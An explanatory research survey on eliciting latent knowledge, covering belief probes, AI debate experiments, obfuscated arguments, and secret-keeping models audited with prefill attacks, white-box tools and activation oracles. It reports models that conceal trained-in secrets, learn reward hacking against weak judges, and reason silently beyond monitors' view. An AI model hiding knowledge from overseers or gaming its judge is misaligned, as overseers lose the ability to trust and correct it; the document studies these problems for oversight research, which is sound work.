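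The same approach worked, less reliably, for other hidden facts. Models that had seen only inputs and outputs of a function could often write its definition in Python, even for unusual ones such as $x + 883$, but they struggled with more complex functions. Other models learned the bias of a coin from individual flips. Telling a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no single document contained enough information to identify the bias. The researchers used the probabilities each model assigned to the two biases to identify which coin it had seen, and were right for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

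A model that has never read "City 50337 is Paris" may still be able to say it, which blurs the line between stated and implicit knowledge. An overseer with the distances and a map could confirm the statement. The secret word of a secret-keeping model such as Taboo is also knowledge of this kind, except that training teaches the model to withhold it.

Knowledge may be easier for a model to report when it has a name. In a variant without names, the researchers trained models on a random mixture of two functions and never hinted that there were two. The models learned to imitate the mixture almost perfectly, but did poorly, although better than chance, when asked to pick out the two functions from a list of five. The missing names may not be the whole explanation, because a mixture is also more complicated to recognise than a city.

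A related study, *Looking Inward* (2024), covers facts about the model itself. Researchers trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too, so the information can't have come from the shared data alone. But the researchers trained the models to make these predictions, and they could get the labels by running the model and observing its behaviour.

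The cities experiment is closer to what ELK needs, because nobody rewarded the model for naming the cities. It still doesn't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, because anyone who had studied the same distances would also say "Paris", and a simulator imitating such a person would give the same answer. The experiment shows that a model can sometimes state something it worked out in order to predict something else, but not whether it would do so when its overseer believed otherwise.

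### Using a distinction without describing it

A drone that can steer around a wall but cannot describe it lacks a connection between its representation of the wall and a word. Something similar can happen with reasoning even when every step could be described in ordinary words. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working, including some that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way.

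That computation presumably includes intermediate results that the model uses but never states. An overseer would understand them and could check them with pencil and paper. But if the overseer asks how the model got its answer, the model may give a valid derivation that isn't the one it used. The overseer can then easily verify the answer without knowing how the model reached it. Having the model write out its reasoning doesn't entirely solve this, because recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out particular content when told to. They still find this hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words.

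Small models seem to do much less of this unspoken reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) asked models for a birth year that required first identifying another person, again without writing the intermediate step. When only one step was needed, every model scored at least 99.1%. When two were needed, only the largest Transformers, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens (pieces of words), reached about 50%, and most models were close to random guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the advantage. These models and GPT-6 Astra took quite different tests, so their scores can't be plotted on a single curve. Still, an elicitation experiment on a small model may be looking for silent inferences that the model hardly makes, in which case its result would reveal little about models that make many of them.

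### Concepts that people lack

Ontology mismatch matters most at the far end of the table. A model might use a category that no human language has a word for, as may be true of some of the chess concepts that researchers have extracted from the program AlphaZero. Telling an overseer about such a category would require teaching the concept first, which might fail.

An overseer can understand a conclusion without understanding the grounds for it. The predictor in the SmartVault might represent tampering in terms nobody could follow, but Christiano and colleagues point out that the overseer wouldn't need to know how the tampering happened. A "no" when asked whether the diamond is still there would be enough to reject the plan.

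An overseer who can't follow the model's grounds has no independent way to decide whether its "no" is honest, whereas Galle's colleagues could look through his telescope and a person could measure the drone's wall. The overseer can only watch for consequences, and in the SmartVault the plan may have been chosen precisely because its visible consequences look fine. The most useful answers from such a model may therefore be simple statements that nobody can verify.

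### What licenses the word "knows"

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model might track the truth because doing so helps it predict the next word. Some critics deny that models know anything because all they do is predict the next word, but Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses what training rewards with how a model earns the reward. Evolution rewarded reproduction, yet people track the truth about at least some things because it was useful. Whether a given model tracks the truth is an empirical question, and they propose four requirements that an internal representation should meet, to a reasonable degree, before anyone calls it a belief.

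Researchers look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe rely on people having something to gain or lose. For example, someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. A language model can't collect the dollar, and there is little reason to think it would want to.

Their accuracy requirement is that what researchers decode should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the truth. This is necessary but easy to satisfy by accident. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier retested another team's probes, which had learned from sentences without negations, and found that they weren't detecting truth. On a set of common facts, adding sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" lowered accuracy from above 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on some other negated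 sentences.

More varied sentences can fix that mistake. A deeper problem is that researchers can train and test a probe only on well-settled facts, and on those, "true" coincides with properties such as "believed by most Westerners". A probe that classifies every checkable sentence correctly might therefore have learned to detect what people think. This is the same ambiguity as the one between the direct translator and the human simulator, with the probe as the reporter.

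Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. Rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change the result, and strong belief in a claim should go with strong disbelief in its negation. Researchers can test this without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. However, what most Westerners believe may be about as coherent as the truth, so testing for coherence doesn't remove the ambiguity.

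Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. An overseer would most like to rely on this requirement, since it would justify applying a probe developed on questions people can check to questions they can't. In 2024 there was some evidence against uniformity, as another group had found that the direction separating true from false statements in a model's activations could differ even between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities.

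The remaining requirement, use, addresses a common objection to probes. A probe can succeed by computing the answer from information in the activations that the model never uses. In that case, it would be wrong to say the model knows the answer. To test for use, researchers alter the representation and see whether behaviour changes. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it recommend a newspaper instead, it was probably using that belief. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that this test is difficult because true beliefs help a model deceive as well as inform, and researchers may not know in advance which behaviour should change.

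*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) has since applied the four requirements. Accuracy was strong in large models, and coherence was moderate. With diverse training data, the probes found directions that were consistent across domains, which supports uniformity more than the earlier evidence did. Pushing activations along these directions reliably changed what the models did, which is good evidence that the directions can influence behaviour. It is somewhat weaker evidence that an undisturbed model relies on them, since a push may also disturb other things that lie along the same direction.

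By this standard, the hidden facts in *Inside-Out* are a borderline case. Gekhman and colleagues give a good reason to think the probe does more than detect uncertainty, which is that ranking all the candidate answers to a question correctly is much harder than recognising one as doubtful. But a correct ranking doesn't show that the model uses the information. If information about the bus's maker never affects anything the model does, the model doesn't know who made the bus in the sense that matters for ELK, however well a probe can extract it. There is some sign of an effect in this case, because the model put a 98% probability on "True" when asked whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, but it also put 98% on "BMW Group", which weakens that evidence.

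A rival approach defines knowledge by behaviour. Wilder argues in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that attributing beliefs to a system is useful if its behaviour is coherent enough for us to infer what it will do. Philosophers hold versions of both views, and Friedl and colleagues avoid choosing between them. The behavioural view has a practical advantage for ELK because it doesn't require labelled examples of facts that nobody can label. On this view, the SmartVault predictor's forecasts are enough for it to count as knowing about the tampering. The forecasts don't show where the information is in the network, or whether any single part represents "tampering", so an overseer would still have to find that information. But an experimenter can use a model's behaviour to establish that it knows something without asking it. For example, if the drone repeatedly flies through narrow gaps that only the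 lidar can detect, and then can't say how wide they are, it has failed to report something it knows.

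## Hiding a text from the judge

In the best-known knowledge-gap experiments, the debaters have a short story that the judge can't see. Much of the evidence in favour of debate comes from this design. It also tests stated facts with unusually little else mixed in.

### The rules of the game

The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Researchers use a hard subset, which readers answered correctly with unlimited time but mostly got wrong with only 45 seconds to look at the story. Michael and colleagues cut each question's four options to two, the right answer and the wrong answer that readers considered the best distractor. In an invented example, the question asks who betrayed the captain, and the options are the navigator and the cook.

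The judge reads the question and writes down a probability for each answer. The two debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. The debater who accuses the navigator might quote a line in which he burns a letter, and the debater who accuses the cook might quote an earlier line that makes the letter look innocent. The software waits until both statements are finished before showing them to the judge, because the debater with the wrong answer often takes longer to write and the delay would be a clue. The judge then adjusts the probabilities, questions the debaters, and either asks for another round or ends the debate.

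Judges try to maximise their average score, which for each debate is

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge finally gives to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The logarithm makes it best for judges to report the probabilities they really believe. The second term makes them economise. For a judge who has reached 80%, another round has to be worth about as much as a rise to 83%. Debaters score the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to their own answer, whether or not it is right.

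Michael and colleagues added the penalty because debaters with unlimited rounds could reveal the whole story, and the judge would then know as much as the debaters did.

### What the judges achieved

Two earlier experiments with human debaters on the same kind of question had found that debate didn't help. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), Michael and colleagues attributed the difference to their longer debates, the judge's freedom to ask questions, and their judges' inability to read the story at all.

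Human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, even though the debates were only 68% as long. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage disappeared. The mistakes in the human sessions suggest why skill might matter. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater might have found. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant had hidden the relevant evidence from the judge, which a better consultant would presumably do more often.

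In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues recovered the advantage with language models as debaters. Each debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. They told the judge to trust only quotations that the checking tool had matched exactly to the story. For each argument, the debater model produced 16 drafts, and another model that couldn't see the story picked the most persuasive one.

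| Judge | Question alone | After consultancy | After debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | Probably at least 89% |

Debate closed a little over 60% of the gap between the model judge's accuracy with no story and its accuracy with the full story. Selecting more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. This is encouraging because the selection didn't use correct answers, which an overseer who needs debate won't have. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters against copies of themselves, which raised judge accuracy by about 4%.

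This may be partly because the story limits how far a debater can mislead the judge. A debater can misread a passage but can't invent one, and a true answer will usually have more passages supporting it. Persuasiveness may favour the truth less when the debaters share no document that the judge trusts.

### When the judge has the same information

Kenton and colleagues tested this by running debates on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, had no article. The ninth combined text with images that everyone could see. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters. The judges were three weaker models and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

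With a hidden article, debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate than it was when answering alone. Without one, the results were scattered:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better answering alone.
- GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did worse with debate.

Debate also made no significant difference on the questions with images. It beat consultancy on every type of task, but Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

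In the tasks with an article, every judge did best when it could read the article. This suggests that debate helped the judges by giving them information from the article, but lost some of it along the way. The comparison isn't entirely fair to debate, though. A judge without the article starts close to guessing and has more room to improve. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that the judges' fine-tuning had prepared them to answer questions but not to assess arguments.

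Later experiments show that debate can help when nothing is hidden. Elasky and colleagues showed judges each programming problem or visual puzzle with a proposed solution, and let a second model, the critic, agree or disagree with the solution. They scored each judge by averaging its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so that a judge who approved everything would score badly. Debate improved this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of five pairs of models, and made no difference for the other two.

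In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges did less checking when they had a critic. Without a critic, one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts reviewed. With a critic, this fell to 16–31%, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's claims. There were only five pairs, and the two conditions held or failed together in all of them, so it is not yet known whether one condition alone would be enough.

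These debates involve more than retrieval. A critic who objects to a program may give an input on which it fails, and no document contained that objection until the critic worked it out. But the judge can then check the objection by tracing the program on that input.

Carro and colleagues also moved away from hidden texts, but did so by using subjects that most people know little about. In October 2026 they reported debates on ten scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Human judges chose between two statements, read a debate about them, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but changed little with consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

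The improvement in individual judges is evidence for debate, but their low starting point makes that evidence look slightly stronger than it is. If judges at 41% had changed their minds at random, they would have drifted towards 50%. They finished slightly above 50%, far below the 88% that human judges reached with verified quotations. The tasks differ too much to say how much of that gap is due to the quotations.

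Weaker models made less consistent judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a drop that chance could explain), and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Debate also failed to help some models that Carro and colleagues had told to start from a false belief, but those models may have just been following the instruction.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to change the judge's mind. The relevant facts were probably in the model judges' training data, while most of the human judges hadn't seen them. If so, the experiment has an information asymmetry even though nobody hid a text from the judges. But the debaters knew facts that people have written down, and a judge could have found most of them in an hour with a search engine.

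Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment least like hiding a story from the judge, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with a model in place of the human raters. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge, and used the true answers only to measure accuracy. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a second player argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the second player, and then held up. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

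This comes closer to ELK in one important respect, because a model that learns to write whatever the judge will believe has the same fault as the human simulator. The researchers could watch that fault develop and see debate limit it. But the model's knowledge took the form of written solutions, and the critic could object to a particular line. In early runs without a word limit, the critic also won nearly every time by writing at length, whether or not the solution was wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which they acknowledge can keep a critic from explaining a subtle point properly.

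### What a verified quotation does for the judge

Suppose the debater who accuses the navigator finds a line in which the narrator says the navigator sold the ship's course to pirates. The debate is then more or less over. The evidence exists as a sentence, so the debater only has to find it. The judge can understand it because it is plain English about a familiar kind of treachery, and doesn't have to trust the debater because the quotation tool guarantees that the line is in the story. Hard QuALITY questions seldom depend on a single line, and the judge usually has to weigh several. But each line is still readable and guaranteed to be in the story, so the debaters can only dispute what to infer from them.

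Suppose the judge knows no French and has to decide whether the writer of a French letter is angry or merely formal. One debater quotes the closing phrase and says that it is cold. The tool confirms that the phrase is in the letter, but it can't confirm that the phrase is cold, which is what the judge needs to know and can't tell from the French. The debater calls it cold because of a pattern learned from a great many letters, perhaps none of which described its own closing phrase as cold.

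The debater could still turn some of its intuition into evidence the judge can read, by showing ten other letters that end with the same phrase and pointing out that the writers were all quarrelling with someone. This works if the impression of anger comes mostly from one phrase. If it comes from hundreds of faint cues that count only in combination, ten letters won't convey it, and the judge can't tell whether the debater picked typical ones. And if a model has no words for the cues, as may be true of the drone that only steers around walls, it has nothing to quote.

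These experiments also differ from ELK in a way unrelated to quotations. When researchers assign one debater to each answer, somebody always argues for the truth, and the researchers measure how well the judge recognises it. In the SmartVault, by contrast, the overseer doesn't know whether the reporter will ever say that the diamond has gone. Competition between debaters is supposed to solve this, but a debater gains by exposing a falsehood only if the judge is convinced. If the footage looks perfect and the debater can't explain the tampering, the judge will believe the footage, and training will teach the debater not to mention the theft. This problem can't easily arise in a hidden-story experiment, because the debater arguing for the truth nearly always has some evidence to show the judge.

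The experiments set out to test whether a judge can find the truth when a capable opponent argues for a falsehood, and they do test that, so it would be unfair to call any of this a mistake. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future models may surpass the people overseeing them in more than what they have read. Hiding a text leaves the judge's reasoning intact and, as Shah and colleagues pointed out for Google DeepMind in 2025, gives researchers a clear stand-in for the reasons behind an AI's behaviour. Because researchers know exactly what information the debaters have and the judge lacks, they can check whether it came out in the debate.

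In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei warned that sophisticated arguments will depend on concepts the judge cannot understand. They hoped to learn about such difficulties from debates between people in which the experts had much more time than the judge, more outside information, or expertise the judge lacked. Hiding a story from the judge gives the debaters more information but not more expertise. It is reasonable to test this easier case first, because if judges couldn't find the truth even when shown the decisive lines, there would be little point in asking them to judge an expert's intuition.

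A more ambitious defence is that debate was never meant to certify knowledge that people can't follow. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the hope that, whenever people rely on an answer, someone will have fully understood why it is correct, without deferring much to the model. On this view, an overseer should not act on an intuition that no one can explain. This policy is coherent, but it means giving up the answers ELK is meant to elicit, such as an unexplained "no, the diamond is gone".

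### Obfuscated arguments

Obfuscated arguments are the closest problem to this one that debate researchers have encountered in practice. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems. Barnes and Christiano wanted a method for learning anything a model knows, a wider goal than the talk's and very close to ELK's. Their working hypothesis is that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by generalising from data. They take debate to be a way of checking step-by-step reasoning, but they found that obfuscated arguments are a problem even for that kind of knowledge.

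An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can find, including the one who made it. A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. The honest debater says that it has prime factors and gives a proof based on a standard test. The dishonest debater picks some number $X$ and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above $X$, and so has none at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. Anyone who could reliably tell which one to attack, for any $X$, could factor the number.

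Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. Longer arguments are a harder problem. Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and the judge has time to check 20 at random. There is a 98% chance that all 20 are correct, as they would be in an honest argument. The honest debater can say there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about an honest argument.

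A debater can produce such arguments without knowing where the error is. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should also support the answer and sound like something an honest person would say. The debater then defends it with further subclaims chosen the same way. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments were almost as hard to judge. Two that they wrote out had around 30 steps each with less than half of the argument expanded. At the most disputed points, the judge had to choose between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, a finer distinction than people can probably make.

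An experienced physicist who has solved many similar problems may see at a glance that the dishonest conclusion is wrong. But this insight doesn't help the physicist find the bad step, because the argument isn't organised around the concepts the physicist used. The physicist may even know from experience that an honest argument of this kind would not look like this, but be unable to show this to the judge. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about computation. An AI may reach its answer in a few steps of its own, while the version that humans could judge is too long for it to write out.

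Obfuscated arguments are therefore one way a trained intuition can fail in front of a judge. They only partly match ELK, because the physicist can state the conclusion, while a predictor that has never connected its own variables with the word "diamond" may not be able to. Hidden-story debates leave little room for this kind of obfuscation. An argument about the captain's betrayal rests on a few passages, and an opponent who has read the story can usually find the passage that undermines it.

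*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the main theoretical answer so far. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins. In the RSA-2048 example, the honest side no longer has to say which claim is false. It can give both claims middling probabilities, and the dishonest prover, who also doesn't know which is false, can't reliably show that either probability is wrong.

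Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computation than its opponent. An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. (They corrected the definition of stability in 2026, after finding an error in the original main theorem.) The protocol rejects correct but unstable arguments because it can't distinguish them from false ones.

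The theorem applies only to questions whose answer, yes or no, has a proof that a limited procedure can check by consulting human judgment. A judgment based on trained intuition may have no such proof. Suppose a model judges the tone of French letters correctly 95% of the time but can't break its judgment into claims that a person could assess. As the prover, the model has no stable argument, and an estimator can beat it by giving its claims low probabilities. This errs on the side of safety, because the judge doesn't accept a claim without good support. But the judge still doesn't learn that the writer is angry, even when the model has detected it.

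## Training a model to hide a fact

Unlike hidden-story debates, experiments with secret-keeping models include a model that won't volunteer the truth. In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues built three kinds of these models, each with a different type of secret, and measured how often a smaller model could discover the secret.

### Three models and their secrets

The Taboo model plays a guessing game. The researchers fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on 300 conversations in which the assistant gives hints about a word and the user guesses wrongly. One hint for "gold" mentions that alchemists dreamed of making it from lead. In another 150 examples, the user demands the word and the assistant refuses. The researchers trained separate copies on the words "gold", "moon" and "flag".

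The side-constraint model is a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each prompt contains an ordinary question and an extra instruction in Base64, a standard code that turns text into letters and digits. In one training example, the question is when smartphones were first made and the encoded instruction is to answer as a telegram, so the reply is full of "STOP". The model learned to follow such instructions from about 43,000 examples, and learned not to reveal them from 5,000 more.

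The user-gender model, also based on Gemma 2, was trained on 500 questions that users ask about themselves. When a user asks how much iron to eat, the recommendation is 18 mg a day in the version with a female user and 8 mg in the version with a male user. In another 150 examples, the user asks "What is my gender?" and the assistant replies that it can't tell. Both Gemma-based models were also trained on ten times as much unrelated chat, because a small, narrow training set can leave artificial traces in a model's activations.

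A model's claim that it can't tell the user's gender might be true, so the researchers gave each model a task that requires knowing its secret. They asked the Taboo model to think of any word and hint at it, and had GPT-4 rate how clearly the hint pointed to the secret word. The side-constraint model had to follow 20 encoded instructions that were new to it. The gender model answered 400 two-option questions, such as which sex chromosomes the user has. All three did far better than the original models, and about as well as the original models did when the prompt stated the secret. This is good evidence that the trained models use the secrets they don't reveal.

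The auditor was Gemma 3 4B for the word and the gender, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can't decode Base64, for the side constraint. It was told what kind of secret to look for and given one prompt and reply, along with whatever an elicitation technique had produced. It was allowed one guess at the word or the gender and five at the side constraint, and GPT-4 rated how close the best of the five came to the real instruction.

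### What the auditor found

The most successful techniques supply part of the conversation and have the model continue it. Prefill attacks supply the start of the assistant's reply, for instance "My secret is:". A variant supplies the start of the user's next message instead, on the theory that the model has learned to keep secrets only when it writes as the assistant.

The white-box techniques look for words or concepts in the activations. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer directly into predicted words, which may include a word that later layers suppress. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits activations into features, many of which people can label.

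The table gives the auditor's scores on direct prompts, which are written to force the model to reveal the secret. Some, for instance, are presented as messages from a developer debugging the game.

| Technique | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the prompt and reply | 1.1% | 13.4% | 50.5% |
| Starting the assistant's reply | 4.3% | 95.9% | 95.5% |
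| Starting the user's next message | 7.2% | 96.8% | 97.7% |
| Best white-box technique for that secret | 4.1% | 52.2% | 87.0% |

The figures for the instruction measure similarity, and a random guess at the gender would be right half the time. Adding noise to the activations had little effect, and so did filling the prompt with examples of an assistant that reveals secrets.

Starting the model's reply for it worked almost perfectly on two of the secrets, but success depends on the opening. The researchers tried ten openings on practice prompts for the gender model, and success rates ranged from 45% to 88%. They could pick the best opening only because they knew the answers. An auditor looking for an unknown secret would need similar practice cases with known answers.

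White-box techniques helped less, probably because a model can refuse a question without activating its knowledge of the secret, leaving little to detect. They helped more on ordinary requests. When the Taboo model gave a hint, the auditor named the word 42% of the time from the hint alone and 85% of the time with the best white-box technique. With information extracted the same way from the original Gemma, which has no secret, the auditor named the word only 30% of the time, so the improvement came from something in the fine-tuned model.

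Hardly any method worked on Taboo when the researchers questioned it directly. When they wrote the start of its reply, the model rarely refused but often gave a wrong word, such as "secret". It gave the right word far more often when they also asked for it in another language. They attribute this to fine-tuning having strongly suppressed the English word "gold" without suppressing its translations.

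*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) improved on these white-box results with a method closer to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined. An activation oracle is a copy of a model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them in English. It is trained on questions about a model's instructions, on yes-or-no classifications and on predicting nearby text, but never on a secret-keeping model. With a single question, an oracle found the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box technique. It scored 59% on the side constraint, compared with 52%.

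Black-box methods still work very well on these secrets, but they may become less effective. *Seamless Deception* (2026) reports that larger models are better at concealing knowledge, and recommends giving auditors access to a model's weights because they can't audit it reliably from inputs and outputs alone.

### Concealment and failure to translate

A model may fail to report what it knows because of concealment, where it has connected its information to the words of the answer but something in its training stops it from producing them. It may also fail to translate, where nothing holds the answer back but the model has never connected its information to those words, as with the drone that steers around a wall without having learned the word "wall".

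Prefilling, or writing the start of the model's reply, can overcome concealment by getting the model past the point where it would refuse. It would not help with the drone, which might well complete "The distance to the wall is:" with a plausible number unrelated to how it steers.

There is a strong case that secret-keeping models test concealment, since fine-tuning taught Gemma to withhold a word it already knew. The answers are a common noun, one of two genders and a short instruction, so an auditor would recognise any of them at once. In their earlier study of 20 Taboo models, Cywiński and colleagues passed the hints to another model, which named the word 54.5% of the time. They describe a one-word secret as "a relatively simple form of hidden knowledge". The side constraint is hardly implicit, because it is a sentence in the prompt, written in a code that Llama could partly read before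 any fine-tuning. If the Taboo model can name its word in other languages, its trouble with English is probably not due to a lack of words for what it knows.

However, the models had to infer two of the secrets, because no reply tells users that they are women and no hint contains "gold". GPT-3.5 had to infer the names of the disguised cities in much the same way. The gender result is more impressive because training never rewarded the model for naming the user's gender and did reward it for saying that it couldn't. It still named the gender correctly about 95% of the time when the researchers wrote the start of its reply. So a model can state something it inferred for another purpose, even after training that discouraged it from doing so.

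That is real evidence about translation, but the translation was easy. The training reply about iron begins with what "most women" need, so the model only had to apply that word to the user. More capable models wrote the Taboo hints to lead a reader to "gold", and a validator checked that the hints were good enough to do so, whereas nobody arranges the SmartVault's footage to point to the word "theft". As with the disguised cities, the results also couldn't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, since anyone who read the 500 replies would conclude that the user was a woman.

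A human simulator also has no suppressed answer to reveal. After an undetected theft, starting its reply with "The diamond is:" would therefore most likely produce "still in the room".

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports that activation oracles, which are tools for reading a model, became worse at naming Taboo models' secret words after being trained on such models. In tests on Taboo models that were trained only on the game and would give hints, an ordinary oracle named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different word and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same word. Probes could still detect the word inside an oracle that failed to name it. An auditor who gets no answer from an oracle therefore can't conclude that the model holds no secret.

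Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tries to tell a model that won't answer from one that can't. The method is based on a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to it. Here the decoys are the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. Dingeto first collects a set $K$ of questions that the model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to hide the answer, and computes

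$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K}\left(x_q^{\text{right}} - \bar{x}_q^{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

where $x_q^{\text{right}}$ is the model's activation at the end of the right option and $\bar{x}_q^{\text{wrong}}$ is the average over the wrong ones. For a new question, the method uses $w$ as the weights of a linear probe, and the option with the highest score is the one the model supposedly recognises as correct.

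When prompts told eight models to give answers they knew were wrong, this method still identified the right option with 70–87% accuracy. On questions the models didn't know, its accuracy was 28–40%, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy fell to about the same level after unlearning, a form of training intended to remove knowledge. The method is therefore a promising way to detect concealment. But a model that knew something in its own terms, and had never connected it to the wording of any option, would presumably show no recognition either, so an auditor using this method would conclude that it didn't know.

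### Censorship in ordinary models

Casademunt and colleagues studied secrets that nobody had implanted for research, using Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These models often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, but they occasionally give the right answer, which is the main evidence that they know it. From 960 questions, the researchers kept the 100 on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate, used ten to tune their methods and tested on the other 90. They took over 1,500 facts for comparison from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model.

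Another model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. GPT-4.1 mini scored 94. With ordinary questions, Qwen3-32B scored 43 and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 17. The researchers single out these methods as the most reliable:

- Few-shot prompting, which puts 16 truthful answers to other questions before the real one, raised the scores to 66 for the larger model and 26 for the smaller.
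- Plain-text completion, which drops the chat format, raised them to 63 and 35. The text describes a censored "Chinese AI" giving the official answer and breaks off after the words "Unbiased AI:", so that the model has to continue.
- Fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated matters raised them to 52 and 40.

Starting the user's next message had been the best technique for all three secret-keeping models, but it lowered both scores for Qwen3-32B. The model usually finished the user's message and then wrote another censored answer. So a technique that works on an implanted secret may fail on one that ordinary training produced.

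Some of the successful methods seem to disrupt the hiding more than they encourage honesty. Few-shot prompting helped even when the examples were random chat unrelated to truthfulness, and fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset also helped. The data used for honesty fine-tuning didn't mention the censored subjects, so it can't have taught the models the missing facts. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model gave 26% of the facts before honesty fine-tuning and 73% after it.

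The two black-box methods on the list also worked on much larger models. Plain-text completion raised DeepSeek-R1 from 15 to 83, and few-shot prompting raised it to 77. Qwen3.5-397B rose from 27 to 76 with plain-text completion and to 51 with few-shot prompting. No method eliminated all false answers.

The falsehoods were fairly easy to detect. When Qwen3-32B judged its own answers as if another model had written them, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on false answers) was 86%, compared with 92% for GPT-4.1 mini. The smaller model reached 83%, compared with 96%. When the models were asked directly whether their last response was inaccurate, the larger model's accuracy fell to 75% and the smaller model's to 34%, worse than guessing. Probes trained on unrelated statements reached 71% and 83%. These figures exclude partly true answers, which would have been harder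 to classify.

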